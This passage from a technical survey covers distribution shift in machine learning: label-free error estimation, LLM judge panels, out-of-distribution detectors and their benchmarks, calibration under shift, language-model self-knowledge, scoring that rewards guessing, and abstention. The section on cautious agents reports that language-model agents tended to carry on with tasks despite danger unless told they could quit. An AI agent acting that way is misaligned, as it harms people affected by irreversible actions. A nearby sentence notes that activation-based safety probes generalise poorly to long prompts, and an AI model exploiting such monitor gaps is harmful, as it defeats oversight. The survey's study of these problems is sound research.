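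When the researchers replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that much of the estimates' accuracy comes from the classifier's own confidence and the threshold. ATC's error of 12 points on CIFAR-10 is about four times what Garg and colleagues had reported on a similar test. The newer study included classifiers saved at different stages of training, which may explain the difference. If so, an estimator's accuracy on one set of models doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

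These methods have also mostly gone back to assuming covariate shift, an untestable assumption that the 2016 agenda aimed to avoid. FRAP's formal setting assumes it, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes it as the common assumption in performance estimation. Other estimators hold something else constant. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the mix of labels in the training data as its reference, and most of its estimates fall within 10 points of the true error. This reference makes most sense if the mix stays roughly the same.

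### Whether partial specification scaled

The agenda raised the concern that partially specified models might work only in simple situations, or give only very cautious predictions. Language models have since provided a large test of this, because developers often use several of them to judge the same answer, which extends the three-predictor case to more predictors.

The approach has scaled well as a way of choosing between answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system in which a language model writes many answers to each question and dozens of other models score them. Weaver assumes that the scorers' errors are independent, estimates each scorer's accuracy from how often pairs of scorers agree, and picks the answer with the best weighted score. On reasoning and mathematics tasks, it chose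 a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average, 14.5 percentage points more often than the first answer was correct.

Weaver still needs labels for about 1% of the questions, to estimate what share of answers is right. This share can also settle the label swap, because swapping right and wrong would turn 30% right into 70%. Weaver's task is also easier than risk estimation, because picking the best answer only requires ranking the candidates correctly, which Weaver may do even if its accuracy estimates are off.

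The independence assumption fits such panels poorly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time, hardly more often than the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. By Kohli's measure, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

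Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous questions, since the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included items on which they disagreed. But in the main test, differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the gap. A more likely cause is that language models share training data and methods, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models this dependence explicitly, but doing so requires the kind of detailed assumption that partial specification avoids.

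*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies how to estimate the share of items for which the true answer to a yes/no question is yes, using answers from a panel of language models. If the question is whether another model's answer is correct, this share is that model's accuracy. When the panel's errors can depend on one another in any way, the share can be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models vote. Assuming that items whose true answer is yes get at least as many yes votes as items whose true answer is no doesn't narrow the range, because votes unrelated to the truth also satisfy that condition.

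Labelled examples narrow the range. In a test on 1,000 responses, of which people had judged 65% to be toxic, GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. Based on the labels, and allowing for sampling error, it catches at least 75.5% of toxic responses and clears at least 82.3% of harmless ones. The toxic share is therefore at most 0.562 / 0.755 = 74.4%, and a similar calculation gives a minimum of 46.8%. Adding the votes of two weaker models did not tighten these limits. This 28-point range is the kind of cautious prediction the agenda described. It holds on new data only if GPT-4 still catches toxic responses and clears harmless ones at or above those minimum rates.

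## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an individual input comes from outside the training distribution. It helps identify which of a model's answers to distrust, which an estimate of the model's average error can't do. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if its score crosses a threshold.

### The baseline of 2016

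The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In October 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest of these probabilities as the score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. This maximum softmax probability requires almost no extra computation, because the classifier already computes the probabilities.

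The probability a classifier gives its chosen class is a poor measure of confidence. "A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. But the probability was usually even higher for real digits, and a detector only needs familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones.

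Hendrycks and Gimpel took their unfamiliar inputs from datasets that others had collected for different purposes. They gave photographs of scenes to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and product reviews to a classifier trained on film reviews. Reusing datasets made experiments easy to run and repeat, and it became the usual practice. However, two datasets may also differ in resolution or cropping, and a detector can use those differences to identify the unfamiliar images.

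They reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. Suppose three familiar photographs score 99%, 90% and 60%, and two unfamiliar ones score 80% and 50%. The familiar photograph scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

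Later papers often add the false positive rate at 95% true positives. Here a "positive" is an input the detector accepts as familiar. If a detector accepts 950 of 1,000 familiar inputs and 300 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones, the rate is 30%. Neither measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If they make up 1% of 10,000 inputs, this detector flags 70 of the 100 unfamiliar ones along with 495 familiar ones, so only about one in eight flagged inputs is unfamiliar.

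The baseline worked well when the unfamiliar data were very different from the training data. Its AUROC was 95% both for distinguishing scenes from CIFAR-10 images and for distinguishing product reviews from film reviews. It was weaker when the data were more similar. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, its AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's. In speech recognition, the AUROC was at least 98% for every kind of background noise tested, but 85% for Chinese recordings.

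In another speech experiment, noise raised the recogniser's error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%. The softmax score detected the noise with an average AUROC of 80%, while a separate module trained to tell clean recordings from artificially distorted ones reached 97%. Because inputs can be detectably unfamiliar without causing many more errors, detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors are different tasks, and Hendrycks and Gimpel tested them separately.

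### What later scores compute

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced **ODIN**, which keeps the softmax score but makes two changes. One is to divide every logit by a large number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Without this step, the score depends mostly on the strongest rival class. For example, if one image has logits of 10, 7, 0 and 0 and another has logits of 8, 4, 4 and 4, the top class gets a probability of about 95% for both. At a temperature of 1,000, the ranking depends instead on how far the top logit lies above the average logit. That gap is 5.75 for the first image and 3 for the second. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that calibration uses much lower temperatures.

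ODIN also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. This tends to raise the score more for familiar images, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. In the best-known result, the false positive rate fell from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on patches of other photographs.

Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the nudge using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset in the test. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. In a later comparison, *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tuned the methods on classes that did not appear in the test. They also excluded some of the image sets from ODIN's experiments because visible processing artefacts made detection trivial. Under these conditions, ODIN did worse than the 2016 baseline on CIFAR-10.

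**Mahalanobis distance.** A classifier of cats and dogs only has to put each image on the correct side of a boundary. An aeroplane may land far from the boundary and receive a very high probability of being a dog, while looking like neither animal. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measured distances between features, the numbers that the network computes just before the logits. Their method takes the average features μ of each class and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. The score of a new image with features f(x) is

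M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class, adjusted for how much features normally vary within a class. Suppose two features vary independently, one typically by 10 units within a class and the other by 1. A departure of 5 units then adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 25 in the second.

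Lee and colleagues' full method combines distances from several layers of the network and nudges the pixels as ODIN does. With each method set to accept 95% of familiar images, the full method caught 90.9% of unfamiliar scenes in one test, and ODIN caught 45.6%. The distance accounts for only part of such gains. In a test with photographs of house numbers, the distance alone caught 54.5%, ODIN 86.6%, and the full method 96.4%.

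**Outlier exposure.** The methods so far leave the classifier as it is. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained it further on a large, varied set of outliers, which excluded the data in the tests. The training objective is

average loss on familiar inputs + λ × average cross-entropy between equal class probabilities and the model's output on outliers.

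The second term penalises the model for favouring any class when it sees an outlier, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. This is meant to teach the model to make uncertain predictions on anything unlike its training data. There was some evidence that it does. A classifier of house numbers, given ordinary photographs as outliers, also became better at detecting emojis. Photographs distorted with noise did not work as outliers, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern.

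Hendrycks and colleagues reversed the usual measure and reported the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. That share fell from 66.3% to 14.0% for a classifier of 200 kinds of objects. For a classifier that sorts questions by topic, it fell from 43.5% to 0.8% when the detector caught 90% of unfamiliar text.

**Energy.** Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Logits of 12, 1 and 1 give exactly the same probabilities as 6, −5 and −5, although the network responded more strongly to the first image. The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps this information:

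E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T),

where fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i and T is again a temperature, usually 1. The energies in the example are about −12 and −6, and the detector flags high values. In a real pair of images, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

Energy lowered the average false positive rate across six sets of unfamiliar images from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. The AUROC fell on photographs of textures. Liu and colleagues argued that energy should follow the density of the training data, since training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. The usual training loss does not guarantee this, because adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not the loss.

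**Nearest neighbours.** The Mahalanobis method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops this assumption. Its detector stores the features of the training examples and scores a new input by the distance from its features to the k-th nearest stored example, where k is chosen in advance. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) explains that this makes the method more flexible, since the features of a class may form several clusters or a curved band. The drawback is that the detector has to store and search the training features.

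### The failure of generative models

Treating a low likelihood under a generative model as a sign of an unfamiliar input can fail badly. The method seemed natural because a generative model, unlike a classifier, must learn the distribution p(x) of its training data. But *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and the outlier exposure paper both reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

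One explanation is that the models had learned low-level statistics, such as how neighbouring pixels relate, and little about what the images show. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* also showed mathematically that one simplified type of model would have the problem whatever its parameter values.

Another explanation is that the most likely inputs may not be typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but nearly every real sequence has between 45 and 75 heads. A detector that flags improbable sequences would accept 100 heads as the most familiar result. Images of house numbers may be a similar case, because they are plainer than most photographs.

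A more general objection is that p(x) is the wrong quantity, because judging whether an input is unfamiliar requires comparing its likelihood under the training distribution with its likelihood under the alternative. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example with numbers instead of images. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar values assigns −2 and +2 the same probability density, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is about 86%. A model that wrongly places the centre far below zero flags only high values as unfamiliar and reaches about 92%, the best possible AUROC.

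Researchers have found partial remedies. Outlier exposure can train a generative model to give outliers lower likelihoods. Another approach divides the model's likelihood by that of a more general model, so that features common to most images cancel out. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) shows such ratios separating familiar from unfamiliar data better than likelihood alone. But Zhang and colleagues left generative methods out of their 2023 comparison because they knew of none that had worked on images at the scale of ImageNet.

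### New classes and new styles

Research on detection calls an input a semantic shift if it belongs to none of the classifier's classes, and a covariate shift if it belongs to one of them but looks unlike the training data. For a classifier trained on photos of cats and dogs, an aeroplane is a semantic shift and a drawing of a dog is a covariate shift. A detector that treats both as unfamiliar will stop the classifier from labelling drawings that it could get right.

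New classes also vary in how much they resemble the old ones. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near cases as differing from the training data only in class, and far cases as also differing clearly in style or domain. For CIFAR-10, the near cases are photographs of other objects, and the far cases include digits and textures. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not divide the cases by meaning, so they grouped them by how well detectors did. Near cases on ImageNet are therefore harder by definition, but the grouping doesn't determine which method does best.

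The results below are AUROC percentages from Zhang and colleagues and include two later methods. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) describes Relative Mahalanobis as subtracting an input's distance to the training data as a whole, so that features shared by familiar and unfamiliar images count less. ASH simplifies the network's internal activations before computing a score.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
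|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

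None of the roughly 40 methods that Zhang and colleagues tested was best throughout. On ImageNet, the 2016 baseline beats nearest neighbours by 5 points on near cases but loses by 5 on far ones. ASH is the best method in the table on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The original Mahalanobis method does little better than guessing on near ImageNet cases. A developer who picks a method by its score on one benchmark may therefore get a poor detector for another task.

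Progress on the hardest cases was also slow. ASH improved on the baseline by about 10 points on far ImageNet cases but by only 2 on near ones. Training the classifier on images altered in various ways raised ASH's score on near cases to 82.2%, the highest that Zhang and colleagues found. The alterations may discourage the classifier from relying on spurious features that also occur in unfamiliar images, although they were not designed for detection.

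Outlier exposure did best on CIFAR-10, but it mainly helped when the training outliers resembled the test outliers. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it scored highest on near cases, one of which was close to its training outliers, but several methods trained without outliers did better on far cases.

Zhang and colleagues then added images of familiar classes in new conditions, such as blurred photographs and drawings, and counted them as familiar. Most methods' AUROC on near ImageNet cases fell by more than 10 points, and the baseline's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. The detectors were responding to changes in style as well as to new classes, and would often flag a blurred dog as unknown.

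### Whether detection is possible, and whether detectors attempt it

A detector trained only on familiar data cannot recognize every kind of unfamiliar input. It has to accept most familiar inputs, and a new distribution may fall entirely within the region it accepts. If the familiar and new distributions overlap, some errors are unavoidable even with complete knowledge of both.

Fang, Li and colleagues studied this formally in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Roughly, they call detection learnable if a method, given enough familiar examples, gets close to the best detector in its family, whatever the unfamiliar data are. They proved that detection is not learnable in several settings, including when the unfamiliar data may follow any distribution, but is learnable under certain restrictions on the data and the family of detectors. As with estimating accuracy without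 labels, success depends on assumptions about the shift, so a good benchmark score is evidence only about unfamiliar data like those in the benchmark.

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors fail for a more basic reason. Softmax and energy scores measure whether a classifier is unsure which of its classes to choose, and distance scores measure whether an input has unusual features. Neither kind of score measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

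One experiment tested distance scores on images of dogs, using a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the classifier's features for the two animals overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 54%. Even when useful features exist, a detector may not identify them. On networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most informative combinations of features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those combinations required the unfamiliar images, and a selection that improved detection on one set of images worsened it on others.

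Uncertainty scores can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so high uncertainty about the label is appropriate even though the photographs are familiar. The AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar images was only about 60%. Classifiers also often make confident predictions on unfamiliar images. When logit-based detectors accepted 95% of familiar images, they also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks trained on ImageNet.

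Li and colleagues also considered several proposed fixes:

- **Measuring uncertainty about the model itself.** Some methods compare the predictions of many plausible models, which should disagree on unfamiliar inputs. More training data make the plausible models more alike, so in their experiment detection got worse as familiar data increased.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters.
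- **Outlier exposure.** It improved detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy on familiar classes in new styles by over 10%, because it had taught the model to be unsure about a wide range of images.

How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. If it is meant to catch errors, it can reasonably measure uncertainty about the label, and it need not flag unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well. This may weaken one of Li and colleagues' examples. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and detectors using uncertainty scores accepted over 95% of sentence pairs from a different collection. But that collection uses the same three labels, so the model may have classified many of the pairs correctly. A detector meant to catch errors should still flag inputs from new classes, because every answer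 the classifier gives for them is wrong.

Their estimate of how much error is unavoidable is also open to question. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and treated its remaining error as the lowest that any method based on features could reach. But a more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot, and Lee and colleagues had found that earlier layers of a network often separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than the last layer does. The wider point still holds, since real detectors did much worse than even the linear classifier.

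### Larger models

Models with broader training have more features that can help detect unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested the image-and-caption model CLIP, which can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. On ImageNet, it detected far cases much better than an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, but its results on near cases were mixed. With a linear classifier fitted to its features, DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection of unlabeled images, did better than the ordinary classifier in every comparison. Li and colleagues later found that even a linear classifier with access to the unfamiliar images had over 5% error on near cases when it used the largest DINOv2 model's features.

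It is less clear what "unfamiliar" means for such models. CLIP has probably seen many of the classes that these benchmarks treat as new, so they test whether it can tell that an image belongs to none of the listed classes. The problem is greater for language models trained on much of the public web, since developers can rarely say which inputs lie outside the training distribution. For these models, it is often more practical to ask whether a request falls within the task the developer intended, or whether the answer is likely to be right.

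Classifiers used as safety checks also degrade under distribution shift. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that these classifiers generalised poorly from short prompts to long ones.

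## Calibration under shift, and what to do when unsure

One goal in the 2016 agenda was a speech recogniser whose confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech, even when its transcripts become less accurate. Such a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

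ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a program that diagnoses skin conditions gives 1,000 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 500 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| 65% to 90% | 300 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| Below 65% | 200 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.5 points. The program is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the others, but these errors don't cancel out because ECE uses absolute values.

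Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still not show which answers to check. The program is right 75.5% of the time, so it could bring its ECE to zero by attaching 75.5% confidence to every answer. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

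### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes/no tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this no longer held for the larger networks of their time. On CIFAR-100, an old five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5% because its confidence was well above its accuracy.

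Training can produce this overconfidence because the usual loss depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class. Even after a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities became worse. Guo and colleagues also found poorer calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but they did not claim to have shown the cause.

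Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a temperature T, as ODIN does. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the top class a probability of 87% at T = 1 and 67% at T = 2. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled data. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. For the 110-layer network, tuning this one parameter cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and temperature scaling worked better on most image datasets than methods with many more parameters. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out data and the test data came from the same distribution.

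### How calibration decays under shift

Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens without that assumption. They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and then applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also tested rotated digits, news articles, advertising data and bacterial DNA. Their comparison included the unmodified network, temperature scaling and several ways of combining many predictions:

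- **Ensembles** average the probabilities of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The main experiments used ten.
- **Dropout** switches off random parts of one network and averages the predictions over many such runs.
- **Variational inference** learns a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single value, and averages over samples from these ranges.

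The table shows the ECE, in percentage points, across all distorted versions of two image datasets. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
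| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method got worse as the distortion increased, and good calibration on the original test data usually did not carry over to distorted data. Temperature scaling did well under mild distortion, but a temperature that suits clear photographs is too low for heavily blurred ones. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made the network's calibration worse.

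Ensembles probably held up best because their members make different mistakes on unfamiliar data. If five networks are each 95% confident, but three predict "cat" and two predict "dog", the average probability of a cat is only 59%. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether extra capacity alone could explain the ensembles' lead, but single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks.

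Ensembles did not always do best. Variational inference did best on digits, though it was hard to get working on larger datasets, and dropout beat ensembles on the most heavily altered advertising data. Even the best method could be badly overconfident. In a DNA test that mixed familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

Newer image models still lose calibration under shift. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud and other disturbances. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles counteracted the loss of calibration. A third method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud, but tripled it on clear images. The ensembles may have failed because their members shared a frozen main network and differed only in the final layer. Ovadia and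 colleagues had found that methods that vary only the last layer did worse on shifted images than the unmodified network.

### Whether language models know what they know

A language model's confidence can refer to the next word, to one of several listed answers, or to the truth of a whole statement. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied the last two kinds in models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse.

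For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer and then judge whether the answer was true. Answers it rated more likely true than false were correct far more often than its answers in general. The researchers also trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. After training on trivia, these predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions.

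The predictions carried over only partly to other tasks. On arithmetic, the model ranked the questions it could answer above those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 93%. But its confidence levels were wrong, giving a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 when the training had included arithmetic. On a story-completion task, it gave low predictions to nearly everything, and the AUROC was 61%.

Calibration improved somewhat with larger models. When GPT-4 gave an answer to a medical exam question about 96% probability, the answer was right 93% of the time, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). GPT-3.5's answers at that confidence were right 55% of the time.

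Training after pretraining often damages calibration. Pretraining on text encourages accurate probabilities, because its loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. Rewarding a model for answers that people prefer gives no such incentive. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one model and found that training on example answers did little harm, while further training on people's preferences left the model significantly miscalibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, which also shows that calibration was good before and worse after.

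Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of a model trained on human feedback by using a temperature of 2.5 on three different tests, though they warned that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) changes the training instead. The model states a confidence q with each answer, and its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. Training with this reward improved both accuracy and calibration.

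### Why common tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks encourage models to guess when unsure. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

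"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75% (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three), and nine at 90%. The paper recommends adding this rule to established benchmarks, because a few separate tests of honesty would have little effect while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

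*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a set of difficult factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. Its index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and runs from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* with an index of 67, and 79% of its answers were correct.

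Those figures imply that Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of the questions and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had an index of 43 and 67% correct, which implies that it was wrong on 24% and again left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. The gain therefore seems to come from greater knowledge, with little change in how often the model abstained. Abstaining is also easy to overdo. A model with only about a billion parameters had the ranking's lowest hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

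Calibration still varies widely between leading models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence above 90%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were correct. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. No model declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining.

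*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model in each generation had the better Brier score (lower is better). Newer models did not always score well, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103. On questions whose answers nobody could know, strong models tended to state 25% confidence, the level for "I don't know", though their guesses were right much more often than that.

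### Answering less often

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The two measures of performance are coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and the error rate among those answers. These are the choices for the skin program from the first table.

| Answer when confidence is | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| At any level | 100% | 24.5% |
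| 65% or more | 80% | 20.6% |
| 90% or more | 50% | 15% |

This trade depends on how well the model's confidence ranks its answers, so an overconfident model can still do it well. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley found that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions were miscalibrated but still predicted which answers were right. Calibration matters for choosing the threshold. A clinic that wants an error rate below 5% might set the confidence threshold at 95%, but with this program its error rate would be far higher than 5%.

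A better ranking sometimes needs information beyond the model's own probabilities. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) tested a method on CLIP and a similar model, both of which can be highly confident in a wrong label. The method compares each image with typical features of the class the model chose, and rejects the prediction if the combined uncertainty is too high. On five image datasets, it caught errors better than the existing methods they tested, with as few as ten example images per class.

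Abstention can't remove errors that a model makes with high confidence. Coverage should fall when distribution shift makes questions harder, but Lehmann and colleagues found that it may not. Under their heaviest simulated cloud, the networks still answered nearly every question, with an average accuracy of 15%.

When a system abstains, someone else may have to decide. If a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as 20 unnecessary reviews by a doctor, a diagnostic system should refer a case whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 20. This assumes that the doctor has time to review the case and would get it right. A sudden shift can produce more referrals than the staff can handle, and if engineers respond by raising the threshold, the system will stop referring some cases that need review.

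### Caution where errors cannot be undone

A classifier can abstain before it does any harm, but a robot or a software agent may already be in the middle of a task when it becomes unsure. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees work by trying every kind of behaviour, which assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. That assumption fails for an agent that could crash a car or delete the only copy of a database.

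A research agenda from the Berkeley center assumes that shift is unavoidable because no training can cover every situation. In one example, a robot learns to make coffee on an empty worktop and then finds a vase in its way. It can't tell from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant. Better learning from the same data wouldn't resolve this, so the robot should notice that the situation is unfamiliar and ask, or do something safe while it waits. People would be too slow and too few to supervise every action of large numbers of agents.

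The researchers have proved that such a strategy can work in principle. In their setting, an agent can ask a mentor for help and some errors are permanent. Their algorithm's performance approaches the mentor's over time, while it asks for help at a rate that falls towards zero. A second algorithm needs no mentor, but it makes stronger assumptions and requires a fallback action known to be safe, such as doing nothing. These results fill part of the gap that Amodei and colleagues noted between cautious control and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. However, the settings are idealised, and a real agent, such as a car on a motorway, may have no safe fallback.

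The center's researchers also tried a simple version with language-model agents. In the prompt, they gave each agent permission to quit and instructed it to do so if it could not rule out harmful consequences. The average safety score rose by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and the helpfulness score fell by 0.03. Without the instruction, the agents tended to carry on even when there was danger.

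### Confidence by the wrong standard

These responses all depend on the system's confidence being low when it is likely to fail. But that confidence reflects its predicted chance of success by the standard it learned, which may differ from the designers' standard.

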